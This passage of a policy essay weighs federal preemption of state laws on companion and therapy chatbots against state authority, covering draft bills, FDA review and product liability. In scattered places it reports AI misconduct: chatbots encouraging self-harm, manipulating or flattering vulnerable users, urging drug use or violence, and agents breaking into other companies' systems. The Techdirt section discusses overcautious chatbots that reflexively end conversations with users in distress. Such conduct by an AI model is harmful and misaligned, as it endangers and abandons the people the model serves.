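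The framework would let states keep enforcing "laws of general applicability" against AI companies, "including particular laws to protect children, prevent fraud, and protect consumers." On a narrow reading, the laws that protect children and consumers are examples of generally applicable laws, so a state could punish a chatbot company under the fraud statute it uses against car dealers, but could not enforce one written specifically for chatbots. On a broad reading, "particular" also covers laws aimed at a specific danger, and New York could defend its companion law as consumer protection for both adults and children.

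The narrow reading fits the rest of the document better. The section on children would preserve states' "generally applicable laws protecting children" and gives as the example bans on child sexual abuse material, which apply however the image was made. SB 243 applies only to companion chatbots, so that exception would not cover its rules for minors, even though they are plainly "child safety protections" under the December order. The administration's written exception for children therefore became smaller between December and March.

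The law firm Kilpatrick, in *Big Headlines, Modest Impact*, reads the framework as preempting every state law on the use or development of AI except generally applicable ones. That reading seems too broad, because the recommendation covers only laws that impose "undue burdens." A state could argue that requiring a short notice every three hours imposes little burden. But the framework does not define "undue burdens," so Congress would have to define the term or leave the question to courts.

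The framework also recommends three specific limits on states:

- They should not regulate AI development at all.
- They should not "unduly burden" the use of AI for something that would be lawful without it.
- They should not penalize developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models.

Under the second limit, Illinois could argue that the main ban in its therapy act is generally applicable, because it treats a chatbot company much like an unlicensed person, who also may not offer therapy in the state. That argument would not save the act's separate rules on how licensed therapists use AI, which apply only to AI.

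In return, the framework proposes that Congress require AI services likely to attract minors to have features that reduce the risk of self-harm and sexual exploitation. It proposes no equivalent requirement for adults who talk to a chatbot about suicide.

Senator Blackburn had meanwhile written her own discussion draft, which the Future of Privacy Forum calls the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Morgan Lewis considered it the clearest example of how the framework could become a statute. The law firm Latham & Watkins said the draft would create a duty of care for chatbot developers and a federal liability framework, making it more prescriptive than the White House recommendations. Morgan Lewis expected such legislation to contain several targeted preemption provisions, each with its own savings clause. The effect on injured users would depend on whether states could impose stricter duties than the federal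 one.

### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The draft defines development as "acts performed or directed by a developer prior to its deployment," as quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

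The draft's exceptions are broad. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office lists exceptions for laws of general applicability, common law remedies, and laws on the use or deployment of AI. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) specifies that product liability claims would survive, along with state rules on offering or distributing AI products. It names a California law on publishing summaries of training data as one the draft would preempt. A federal version would also replace state laws on frontier model safety. The document doesn't list any companion or therapy laws among those that would be preempted.

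DLA Piper concludes that laws on companion bots would be unaffected, but Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, concludes the opposite. ARI's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) argues that rules against chatbots encouraging self-harm are "development-level requirements by definition," because companies can comply only by training their models differently.

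ARI's claim about compliance is too strong. A company can run a separate filter that detects suicidal messages and displays a crisis number, without retraining the model. The argument is stronger when applied to Washington's ban on manipulative engagement, since a filter may not catch flattery spread across hundreds of replies. The Future of Privacy Forum expects laws on how companies offer chatbots to be easier to preserve than laws that require changes to how they train, test or design a model before release.

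The case on California's slaughterhouse rules gives ARI some support. California banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk and argued that it was regulating sales, not slaughterhouse operations. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2012 because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated. A company could similarly argue that a state rule on a chatbot's replies regulates how developers train it. The state would have a good answer because the House draft expressly protects laws on deployment and applies only to laws that "specifically" regulate development. That language probably protects most chatbot statutes from preemption, but a company could still litigate the question for much of the three years.

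The quoted definition also does not settle which deployment counts when a company retrains a chatbot that millions of people already use and then releases the new version. The retraining happens after the original release and before the new one.

If the draft did preempt a state chatbot rule, it would put little in its place. Its safety requirements apply to frontier developers and focus on "catastrophic risk," which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes as a foreseeable risk of death or injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. That description does not cover one user's growing dependence on a companion chatbot.

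The draft had bipartisan sponsors, but the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. In July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. It again focuses on catastrophic risk. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill would set uniform standards for audits, transparency and incident reports, and that its sponsors present it as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

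### The autumn drafts and the chatbot bills

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing a Reuters report, describes the next proposal, a draft under discussion by Republican Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar. The draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text by mid-September, so its effect on chatbot laws was unknown. A preemption clause limited to catastrophic risk would leave chatbot laws in place, but one covering all state regulation of advanced models could remove many of them, because ChatGPT runs on such a model.

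In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the bill would override some state laws, but Anthropic conceded that the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

A separate group of bills would regulate chatbots directly. By June 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum had counted five major ones: the CHAT Act, the GUARD Act, the SAFE BOTs Act, the Youth AI Privacy Act and the CHATBOT Act. As introduced in 2025, the GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to check users' ages. The SAFE BOTs Act, introduced in the House that December, is milder and relies largely on disclosures and crisis information for minors. Bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

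Even without an express preemption clause, these bills could affect state chatbot laws because state laws could conflict with them once enacted. If a federal law let 15-year-olds use companion chatbots with certain safeguards and a state banned that use, a company could obey both laws by excluding 15-year-olds. It could still argue that the state ban obstructed Congress's choice to allow them access.

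An express preemption clause could remove more state law, depending on its wording. If a federal statute on minors displaced state laws "covering" the same matters, it might remove California's break reminders for minors but leave New York's reminders for adults. If it displaced every state law "related to" chatbot safety, it could remove both, and adults would lose their reminders because of a statute about minors. If it set only minimum standards, states could keep both rules.

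### Five state rules under each proposal

The table shows how the three proposals with known wording would affect five kinds of state rule. The last column covers the child safety exception in the December order, which would matter if Congress copied it into a statute. "Disputed" means the result depends on contested wording.

| State rule | 2025 moratorium (House text) | White House framework | Obernolte-Trahan draft | Within a "child safety" exception? |
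|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois-style therapy ban | Disputed: the license rule also covers humans, but limits on clinicians' use of AI fall | Disputed: "general applicability," for the same reason | Probably survives as a rule on offering a service | No |
| Suicide protocol for all ages | Falls | Disputed: "undue burdens" and "particular laws" | Probably survives; disputed if it requires retraining | Disputed, and at most for minors |
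| Ban on manipulating minors | Falls | Disputed: "particular laws to protect children" | Disputed: "development" | Yes |
| Suit under a general consumer protection act | Survives if the act treats AI like comparable systems | Survives | Survives | Only if the case concerns a child |
| Design-defect claim by an injured user | Probably survives; disputed | Probably survives | Survives | Disputed, and only if the user is a child |

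The consumer protection row holds only if the duty itself is general, such as a duty not to deceive customers. Washington enforces its companion chatbot law through the state Consumer Protection Act, but the duty not to manipulate minors comes from a statute about chatbots. A company could argue that enforcing an AI-specific duty through a general act does not make the duty generally applicable, and it would probably be right.

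The moratorium's reference to state "laws or regulations" would have helped injured users bring design-defect claims, as similar words in the federal boating statute did. However, the House text also mentioned civil liability among the requirements it would restrict, so companies could have argued that it covered those claims. The White House framework is less clear about suits by people other than the user. If a chatbot encouraged a user to attack a neighbor, the neighbor's claim might count as penalizing the developer for a third party's unlawful conduct.

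The Obernolte-Trahan draft preserves common law remedies, so a family could ask a jury to find a company at fault for training its chatbot to flatter a vulnerable user. But the state legislature could not pass a law specifically about that training until the three years were over.

Adults would lose the most protection under an exception limited to children. If Congress preserved only "child safety protections," a court might let California enforce SB 243's suicide protocol only for minors, and operators would then need to know which users were minors. Illinois's ban, Utah's limits on selling health data and New York's three-hour reminders protect people of any age and are not mainly about children. An adult who relied on a chatbot while depressed could still sue over an injury or allege deception under a general statute, but neither option would require the company to refer that person to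 a crisis line beforehand.

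## The case for one national rule

Supporters of a national rule see many of these state protections as burdens that Congress should lift. The White House and its allies want a light federal standard for AI in general. A narrower proposal would preempt state law only for AI in health care, and only if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gets better ways to review it.

### A light standard for all AI

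President Trump called for "one Federal Standard" on AI in November 2025 (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). In his December order, printed in the Federal Register, he argued that fifty sets of rules make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups," and that some states regulate beyond their own borders. By March 2026, the White House was calling AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that states should not regulate at all.

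The argument that a state's chatbot law affects people outside that state has some force, because a developer trains a model once and then offers it everywhere. If Washington State's ban on manipulating minors leads a company to retrain its model, teenagers in Texas will probably use the retrained version too. The argument is weaker for a crisis protocol or a reminder, which a company can add for one state's users without changing the model.

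In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer (2025), a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, gave a House subcommittee a fuller version of the argument. He expects companies to follow whichever large state has the strictest rules, because building a separate product for each state is impractical, and this would deny lighter regulation to states that prefer it. He objects that "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation." He also argues that when one state's experiment applies to everyone, states no longer serve as the laboratories that defenders of state lawmaking often describe, where one state tries a policy and the others learn from the result.

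He also argues that compliance is hardest on what he calls "Little Tech." A large company can spread its legal costs over millions of users, while a startup has similar costs and far fewer customers. He adds that Democratic governors share his worry about a patchwork of state laws. Jared Polis of Colorado endorsed a moratorium on state AI laws. Kathy Hochul of New York, which has a companion chatbot law, said that differing state rules were not "a model for inspiring innovation."

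Thierer's plan would preempt less than his rhetoric suggests. He would preempt state rules on frontier models and state requirements for audits and impact assessments aimed at algorithmic bias. For new child safety rules, he suggested that a federal working group coordinate standards and definitions. States could still use generally applicable laws against harmful AI. The plan would not clearly preempt California's SB 243. The R Street Institute likewise accepted in *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* that a national framework "need not completely preempt all state laws related to AI systems."

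Thierer is nonetheless pessimistic about chatbot laws. He predicted that 2026 would bring a "crazy-quilt of conflicting and confusing chatbot policies," according to R Street Institute's *Rising concerns over AI chatbots prompt legislative action*.

### What the patchwork has cost so far

The number of bills is a poor measure of the burden because most never become law. Thierer told the subcommittee that more than 1,000 AI bills were pending across the country. Thomason, Bucshon and colleagues (2026) report in *The history of state preemption and medical device regulation* that states introduced about 260 AI bills in the first half of 2025 and enacted 22. Those figures cover AI of every kind, so fewer affect chatbots.

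The claims about costs are mostly predictions. American Action Forum's *AI Companions* warns that California's companion law could fragment the market and raise compliance costs, but gives no figure. Thierer's testimony cites two cost estimates by the economist Will Rinehart in a footnote. Both appeared before the New York and California companion laws took effect, so neither could have measured what those laws cost. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, a rebuttal to an earlier article by Thierer and Kevin Frazier, says they "don't even bother to estimate" the costs of regulation. It calls those costs trivial for trillion-dollar companies, which is probably right but doesn't address the costs to startups.

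There is better evidence of companies changing what they offer. Ash, an app marketed as the first AI designed for therapy, stopped accepting users in Illinois after the state passed its therapy act. At first, people there who tried to set up a profile saw a notice that the state was still working out its policy, according to Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025). By October, Ash was using the notice to urge them to email their legislators about "misguided legislation," as Shastri (2025) reported in *People are talking to this AI startup’s cartoon panda*. Earkick, whose chatbot appears as a cartoon panda, stayed in Illinois, though its chief executive called parts of the law "very muddy."

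Two companies with similar apps thus interpreted the same statute differently and did opposite things, which suggests that unclear drafting causes problems of its own. But Ash's withdrawal is evidence about the effect of a strict rule and provides little evidence about the effect of differences between states. A national ban with the same wording would have removed Ash everywhere. Under separate state laws, legislatures in the other 49 states could at least choose differently.

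Florida has asked for something closer to what Thierer fears. In September 2026, its attorney general requested a temporary injunction that would require OpenAI to keep minors off ChatGPT, limit the chatbot's humanlike features, and stop developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party, according to *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT* (Scribner, 2026). Restricting model development would affect users far outside Florida. If the court granted the injunction, OpenAI might have to change ChatGPT in the state or stop offering some services there, though a complete shutdown is an extreme scenario.

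The Florida request is an awkward example for supporters of preemption, however. The suit accuses OpenAI of deceptive and harmful practices, and Scribner presents it as a use of consumer protection law, the kind of generally applicable law that Thierer and the White House would leave in place. A statute that preempted only AI-specific laws might not touch it. (The White House's separate proposal to keep states from regulating AI development might block part of the request.)

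Companies can also offer different versions of a chatbot to different users. Character.AI built a separate, more restrictive model for users under 18, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. Scribner notes that OpenAI could use location-based restrictions to tailor ChatGPT for Florida. Selling one product everywhere is therefore partly a business decision, though maintaining a separate version for each state would be much harder for a startup.

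MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* reports that states are developing similar frameworks for companion chatbots. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* emphasizes that definitions of "chatbot" vary widely across bills, and sees early signs of a patchwork. These findings are compatible because states can impose similar requirements but apply them to different companies.

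New York, Washington and California each set their own schedule for reminders, but a company could satisfy all three by reminding adults every three hours and minors every hour, and including a suggestion to take a break. It could also avoid most arguments about definitions by doing this for all its users. The reminders might annoy some adults in states without such a rule, such as Ohio, but the company would need only one version of its product.

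This exposes a tension in the case against state laws. Companies that follow the strictest state everywhere face one demanding set of rules rather than fifty, but if they tailor their products by state, the strictest state doesn't govern the rest. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argues that worry about a patchwork "bears little resemblance to reality" because active states are increasingly setting de facto national standards. That would reassure a compliance officer, but Thierer would see it as close to conceding his objection. Both problems can exist at once, since a company might follow California's reminder rules nationwide and withdraw from Illinois over its therapy rules, but evidence for one problem isn't necessarily evidence for the other.

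### Preemption for health care AI alone

Thomason and colleagues reject the blanket approach of the 2025 moratorium. They propose that Congress preempt state product rules only for AI used in health care, and pair this with a modernized FDA review. Their model is the 1976 law that gave the FDA authority over medical devices and barred differing state requirements.

The authors have ties to institutions that would be involved. Larry Bucshon, now at the law firm Holland & Knight, was vice chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee's health subcommittee. Brian Miller, of Johns Hopkins and the Hoover Institution, was an FDA medical officer, and Brian Yagi was a legal intern at the agency. Case Thomason is at the University of Michigan Law School. These ties give the authors relevant experience and perhaps more confidence in the FDA than an outsider would have.

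Some supporters of one national rule think states should lead where local values or resources differ, as with zoning or hunting seasons, but not where consistency matters, as with which side of the road people drive on. They see little reason for medical device standards to differ by state, since a device should be as safe in Nevada as in Vermont. States would still regulate how doctors use the device.

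Thomason and colleagues also worry about laws that were not written with medicine in mind. Several states have passed or considered rules for "high risk" AI that would cover medical software and require impact assessments for each state. Some would let patients opt out of having the AI used in their case. Developers might avoid the stricter states, leaving patients there with fewer tools. They expect the burden to fall hardest on small projects, such as a clinician working with a few programmers. Like Thierer, they assert this without measuring it.

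In exchange for preemption, the FDA would offer voluntary alternatives to its existing routes to market. For a device that combines hardware and software, the agency would review the components first and then the performance of the whole. It would follow standalone software throughout the product's life, and the developer would be responsible for monitoring it after release. This second route suits chatbots better than a single review before sale, because a company can change a chatbot's behavior with an update. Under the proposal, the FDA would also hire more software engineers and AI specialists and keep its requirements as light as safety allows.

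This proposal is stronger than the light national standard because it would replace the state rules it removes with federal review. Applying it to chatbots raises two problems, though. The first is that the FDA does not regard many of the chatbots people confide in as medical devices. Thomason and colleagues acknowledge that exemptions for wellness and administrative tools arguably leave whole classes of AI unregulated by the agency. They also complain that a wellness tool exempt from FDA review must still satisfy state laws, but those laws may be most of the oversight an exempt chatbot gets. If Congress preempted state rules for all "health care" AI while the FDA continued to exempt wellness apps, a company could avoid both state rules and FDA review by calling its chatbot a wellness coach.

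The paper describes its national standard as a "floor" for safety. A preemption clause like the 1976 one would also make it a ceiling, because states could not require more. If the FDA had exempted a product, that limit on states might still apply even though there was no federal minimum.

The other problem is where to draw the line between a product and medical practice. With a CT scanner, the FDA can judge the machine while a state licenses the radiologist. A therapy chatbot does the talking that a therapist would otherwise do. Illinois treats that as the practice of therapy, which the proposal would leave to states, but a developer would say that the chatbot is a product whose safety belongs to the FDA. The proposal does not settle which view is right, and whether the Illinois ban would survive depends on that.

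### Whether bans keep useful tools from patients

The access argument begins with a shortage of mental health providers. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told Shastri that the country has too few of them, that care is expensive, and that even insured patients have uneven access. Nearly half of Americans with a known mental health condition never seek professional help, according to Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide*, and some of them avoid it out of shame. A chatbot is available at 3 a.m., and some people find it easier to be candid with one.

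The best evidence that such a tool can help comes from Therabot, a chatbot that a Dartmouth College team built to treat people with anxiety, depression or eating disorders. The team trained it on therapy vignettes and transcripts they wrote themselves to illustrate evidence-based responses. In March 2025 they published the first known randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment. After eight weeks, people who used Therabot had meaningfully milder symptoms than people who did not, and users rated it similarly to a human therapist.

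Random assignment makes this much better evidence than testimonials, but the trial compared Therabot users with people who did not use it, so it doesn't show that the chatbot works as well as a therapist or better than ChatGPT. A human also monitored every interaction and stepped in when a reply was harmful or departed from the evidence. A company that sold the same software without that supervision would be selling a product the trial did not test. Nicholas Jacobson, the clinical psychologist whose lab leads the research, called for larger studies and said the field should proceed with "much greater caution."

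The evidence for companion chatbots is weaker. Techdirt cites a Stanford study of more than 1,000 Replika users, 30 of whom said the chatbot had helped them avoid suicide. This finding deserves attention, particularly from legislators who hear mainly about deaths. But nobody can know what those 30 people would have done without Replika, and Techdirt concedes that self-reporting is a limitation and that the data are a few years old.

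The Illinois act would probably forbid Therabot, because it requires that therapy offered to the public be "conducted by an individual who is a licensed professional," as quoted by the American Enterprise Institute. A company could argue that the clinician monitoring the conversations conducts the therapy, but that argument looks weak because the act also bars licensed professionals from letting AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients. A research trial might fall outside the act because it does not offer a service to the public, but a commercial launch would not.

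Nevada's ban would cover Therabot even more clearly, because its makers programmed it to provide mental health treatment. Tennessee would only stop a company from representing it as a qualified professional, and Utah would allow it with the required disclosures.

The strictest laws therefore cover the kind of tool with the best evidence behind it, but mostly do not cover general-purpose chatbots. They also leave out products with more modest descriptions. Illinois, for example, does not restrict apps sold only as self-help (Quartz, 2026). In autumn 2025, Earkick's website changed its description of its chatbot from "Your empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care." Relabeling a product costs little, but a developer who runs a trial in order to claim that a product treats depression triggers the ban by making that claim.

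Jacobson complains that Illinois offers no clear route for showing that an app is safe and effective. This is a good objection to the Illinois act, and it supports Thomason and colleagues' position more than the White House's, because a reformed FDA review could provide that route. A light federal standard that only removed the ban would allow Therabot along with every untested competitor.

In defense of the ban, IDFPR (2025), the Illinois department that enforces the act, cited a news report of a therapy chatbot that recommended "a small hit of meth" to a fictional former addict, and expert testimony against treating AI as a cheaper alternative to expert care. Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the Illinois and Nevada laws through his affiliation with the National Association of Social Workers, thinks that offering a bot to someone with suicidal thoughts because there are too few therapists is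 "such a privileged position." He has a point about people in crisis, but his argument is less persuasive for someone with mild anxiety who faces a long wait. In October 2025, Wright thought that a scientifically grounded, human-monitored chatbot could help people before a crisis, but that none was on the commercial market.

### Liability and people in crisis

A post on the technology policy blog Techdirt, drawing on work by law professor Jess Miers and her student Ray Yeh, argues that the threat of lawsuits makes chatbots worse at helping suicidal users. A company cannot tell in advance which conversation will end in a death. Clinicians often cannot either, since about half of people who die by suicide deny any suicidal intent to their doctors in the preceding weeks or month. A company that fears being sued will therefore give out the 988 crisis line number at any hint of distress, or end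 the conversation.

That could harm someone who already knows about 988 and has turned to a chatbot for something else, because they may feel dismissed or ashamed. Some suicide prevention training teaches people to build trust and talk openly before suggesting a referral. Techdirt proposes a targeted liability shield for companies that offer mental health support, so they can invest in better ways of detecting risk and bringing in trained people.

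The proposal borrows from Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Before that law, a court ruling had left online services that moderated content at greater legal risk than services that did nothing. Techdirt argues that chatbot companies face the same perverse incentive, because trying to help users increases their legal risk. The comparison is imperfect because a chatbot company's product writes the reply, while a social network mostly hosts what its users write.

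Companies seem to respond to lawsuits roughly as Techdirt expects. According to Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, OpenAI made ChatGPT more restrictive after the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose family sued the company. Character.AI, which another bereaved family had sued, added safety tools and then ended open-ended conversations for users under 18. But these changes don't show whether people in distress were worse off. OpenAI later said it had new tools and could relax most of the restrictions, so companies may become more cautious and also invest in better tools.

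One reader commented on the Techdirt post that a physical object that occasionally persuaded people to kill themselves would be taken off the shelves, however useful others found it. The comparison is blunt, but it shows a drawback of a legal shield, which might protect a company that had ignored obvious warning signs along with one that had tried hard and failed. The shield could be limited to companies that met certain standards of care, but someone would have to write those standards.

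Techdirt also overstates what California did when it describes providers as liable for any conversation "later linked to harm." Under SB 243, an injured user must show that the operator violated the statute, which requires a crisis referral but allows the chatbot to continue the conversation. Ordinary tort claims remain a broader concern, because a jury reading a transcript after a death may find the warning signs more obvious than they were at the time. But a jury could also fault a company whose chatbot abandoned a suicidal teenager, so the risk of liability gives companies some reason to continue these conversations as well as to end them.

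### Objecting to a rule without wanting preemption

Someone can believe that Illinois's ban on AI therapy is a mistake and still think the state should be free to enact it. Supporters of preemption must also argue that Congress would do better, or that variation between states is harmful even when each law is sensible.

Public Knowledge, a technology advocacy group, shows that the two positions can be held separately. It agreed with Governor Newsom's 2025 veto of California's bill restricting minors' access to chatbots, and it dislikes the broad age restrictions in a New York bill. It also objects to two federal bills. In its view, the AI LEAD Act, which would let people bring federal product liability claims over AI, would burden small open-source developers who cannot control how others use their models, while a wrongful death suit would be "a mere nuisance" to a company the size of OpenAI.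 The GUARD Act, it says, would keep minors away from chatbots that might benefit them. These objections are to the content of the rules, and enacting the same rules federally would apply them nationwide.

The same goes for crisis referrals. If reflexive 988 messages hurt people, a federal law requiring them would spread the harm to states that now have no such rule. Techdirt's argument doesn't depend on Congress displacing the states, and the policies Techdirt praises include a Pennsylvania proposal to fund AI that identifies suicide risk among veterans.

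R Street's reaction to Senator Blackburn's draft shows that uniformity is not its only goal. She proposed a federal law, yet the think tank called it "radical" and said that such a regime "must be wholly rejected," because it contained too many mandates and open-ended liability provisions. R Street wants a light national rule, which is a respectable position, but the cost of complying with fifty different laws cannot justify it, since a strict national rule would remove that cost too. Supporters of a light rule have to argue that the protections themselves are not worth the burden they impose.

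Timing also separates the two versions. In Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026), a group of organizations asked Congress to preempt certain state AI laws temporarily while it developed a lasting framework. R Street Institute's *AI laws could stifle innovation, but broad preemption would be ‘reckless’* describes a precedent that Thierer favors, a 1998 law that stopped states from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years. But pausing state chatbot laws could leave users without crisis protocols, a risk the tax pause did not carry. The rebuttal on the New York State Senate's website argues that the actual alternative to a patchwork of state laws is almost no lasting federal AI law, rather than a coherent federal one. Congress could meet that objection by writing the Thomason proposal so that state rules for a type of chatbot lapse only once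 the FDA has begun reviewing that type.

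## The case for leaving states free to act

Most defenders of state authority would welcome a federal law on AI. They disagree with the White House about what should happen to state law once Congress passes one, and about what states should do in the meantime. Some want a national minimum that states can exceed. Others mainly want states to keep experimenting while Congress is stalled. The law professor Catherine Sharkey would preserve injury lawsuits alongside any agency review.

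### A federal floor for mental health AI

Aldhalimi wants Congress to set baseline duties in consumer protection, medical devices and health data, where federal agencies already work. States could then "continue to build additional protections." They would also keep control of licensing, so Illinois could still decide who may offer therapy and how therapists may use AI. At present, a chatbot user in Utah has specific protections, while someone using a similar tool in another state may have almost none.

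The duties would depend on how risky a tool is. Aldhalimi borrows from the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary federal framework, which defines AI risk by the likelihood and severity of harm, and from the European Union's AI Act, which sorts systems into four risk tiers. A mindfulness app might carry minimal risk. A chatbot that gives therapeutic advice or a tool that transcribes therapy sessions could be high risk. A companion that manipulates or deceives users to sway their emotions might be prohibited. Unlike the federal framework, these standards would be mandatory.

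Because the tiers follow a tool's function and context, a company should not be able to escape them by renaming its AI counselor a self-care chatbot. The tiers are harder to apply to ChatGPT, which might explain a breathing exercise in one conversation and respond to suicidal thoughts in another. Regulators would have to either treat the whole product as high risk or attach duties to particular kinds of conversation.

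Aldhalimi argues for a stronger federal framework by pointing to health insurance. Federal law requires insurers that cover mental health care to cover it on par with medical and surgical care, but federal and state regulators share enforcement, and patients' access to care has varied widely by state. This example is also a reason to doubt Aldhalimi's proposal, because it too would divide responsibility among several federal agencies and the states, with a new office to coordinate them.

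At least one Republican in Congress, Senator Blackburn, has sponsored a bill that would set a federal floor for AI regulation. The bill would override state AI laws only where they conflict with it and would let stronger state protections stand, according to Reed Smith's *Federal AI activity and the growing tension over state preemption*.

### State experiments while Congress is stalled

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes states as "regulators of first resort" for technologies on which Congress has been slow to legislate. Health AI is one of these technologies. Shachar, Blumenthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preemption at the Intersection of Health Care and Artificial Intelligence*, note that federal agencies review only a fraction of the medical AI that affects patients' care, while every state introduced AI legislation in 2025. According to Stanford FSI's *Regulation of Health and Health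 Care Artificial Intelligence*, Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, finds that health AI tools often fall into gaps between agencies' powers.

The argument for state experiments can be modest. EMHIC Global's *The States Step In to Regulate AI*, a digest of research on state health AI bills, counts 99 bills introduced between January 2023 and June 2025, of which 16 became law. It concludes that a sensible federal scheme would strike a better balance than the states can, but that state experiments are "necessary and welcome" until Congress acts. It also criticizes the state bills for emphasizing consumer protection and neglecting whether tools are safe. It recommends requiring health care organizations to test AI tools before use and monitor them afterward. That could protect a hospital's patients, but it would do little for a teenager who gets a companion app directly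 from the company.

Economic theory offers another argument for state regulation. Fu and Phillips-Robins describe a view that each issue belongs with the most local government that can manage it and that bears the full effects of its own policy. State rules work better than a single national rule when people gain more from rules that fit local conditions than companies lose from having to follow different ones. This supports letting states decide how cautious to be about AI therapy, on which Illinois and Utah differ. It gives less support to fifty different suicide protocols, because suicidal users need much the same help in every state.

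States also need to learn from their experiments, and some evidence suggests they do. Early state laws on telemedicine and electronic health records shaped later national standards, according to Digital Health Insights. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, found that after governors vetoed or derailed broad AI bills, legislators proposed narrower ones. Colorado's governor called a special session in August 2025 to reconsider the state's sweeping AI law, months before the December executive order. The legislature replaced that law with a much narrower one in May 2026, according to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker*, though the xAI lawsuit may also have influenced that decision.

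Neil Chilson, a technology policy analyst, objects in Nicastro's *Strangling AI, One State at a Time* (2025) that experiments must stay contained: "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment." This objection, like Thierer's, applies better to a rule that forces retraining than to a crisis notice. The states' experiments may also not be independent. If Google helps draft chatbot bills in several states, as McQue reported, similar laws in those states may reflect one company's preferences more than lessons each legislature learned separately.

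Officials of both parties want to keep state authority, though they differ on how much. On November 22, 2026, the National Governors Association published principles under which the federal government would handle national and international risks in AI development, while states would protect residents and govern how people use AI. The principles come from a council led by Democrats Wes Moore of Maryland and Josh Stein of North Carolina and Republicans Mike Braun of Indiana and Spencer Cox of Utah. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘Humans must stay in control’* that the four governors urged Congress to be careful about overriding state laws, which is milder than asking it not to. The principles' line between development and use resembles the one in the Obernolte-Trahan draft, so it would not settle whether Washington State could ban manipulative chatbot behavior that a company can change only by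 retraining.

That September, 26 attorneys general took a harder line in a letter to Congress. They asked for federal AI regulation that includes a "prohibition on preemption of state laws" and lets state officials enforce the federal rules, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026). The press release calls the coalition bipartisan, but most of the signers are Democrats. Their letter was mainly about AI agents that had broken into other companies' systems.

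### Lawsuits beside agency review

An agency that reviews a product before sale can judge only the risks that testing has revealed. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, uses drugs as an example. The FDA examines clinical trials, but new dangers appear once a much larger and more varied group of people takes the drug. The manufacturer is usually in the best position to notice these dangers, but it may not look very hard unless missing them would cost it money.

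The threat of a lawsuit makes ignorance expensive. A company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to keep testing its product after release, and it can take what it learns back to the agency, which can then tighten its requirements. Lawsuits can also produce information directly. Before trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, so a family suing a chatbot company might obtain safety tests, or messages showing that employees knew an update had made the model more flattering. (If the company settles, it may be able to keep much of this confidential.)

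Sharkey thinks this process is most useful when a technology is new and regulators do not yet know what to require. Sharkey's *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024) gives the example of fracking, which involves pumping fluid into rock to release oil and gas. When the practice emerged, nobody knew enough about the danger to groundwater to write ideal rules. Sharkey argues that in such a period injured people's lawsuits can reveal risks and let companies try different ways of reducing them, until regulators know enough to set a standard. The law professor Thomas Merrill instead concluded from fracking that the United States did well to go ahead, because many of the feared harms never occurred. Under either approach, some chatbot users may be hurt before anyone writes a rule.

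The approach suits a product that keeps changing, because a manufacturer's duties continue after sale. In Sharkey's view, an AI developer therefore cannot test a model before release and then ignore what happens when people use it. A developer whose model runs inside another company's companion app might be liable, much as the maker of a defective part can be.

Sharkey's proposal would still let federal review block some lawsuits. According to The Regulatory Review's *Bridging the AI Regulatory Gap Through Product Liability*, a court would ask whether a claim raises risk information that the FDA did not consider when it approved the product. If the agency had approved a therapy chatbot after studying how it answered suicidal messages, the test would block a claim that merely disputed the agency's judgment about those answers. It would allow a claim that the chatbot had deepened a user's delusions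 over several months, if the FDA had never considered that danger. The test would not block any claims against a chatbot that the FDA had never reviewed.

Companies seem to take product liability claims seriously. At a Supreme Court argument in 2023, Google's lawyer said she was worried about product liability claims over design choices, but not about defamation claims. Sharkey acknowledges, however, that product liability has typically dealt with distinct physical injuries. A suicide fits that pattern better than a user's slow withdrawal from friends, so lawsuits would probably reveal more about the worst outcomes than about gradual dependence. For these claims to succeed, courts must also accept that a chatbot is a product. Sharkey argues that they should because AI can cause harm on a massive scale, but a company could compare its therapy chatbot to a professional service, which courts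 have traditionally exempted from strict product liability.

### What Congress did with earlier technologies

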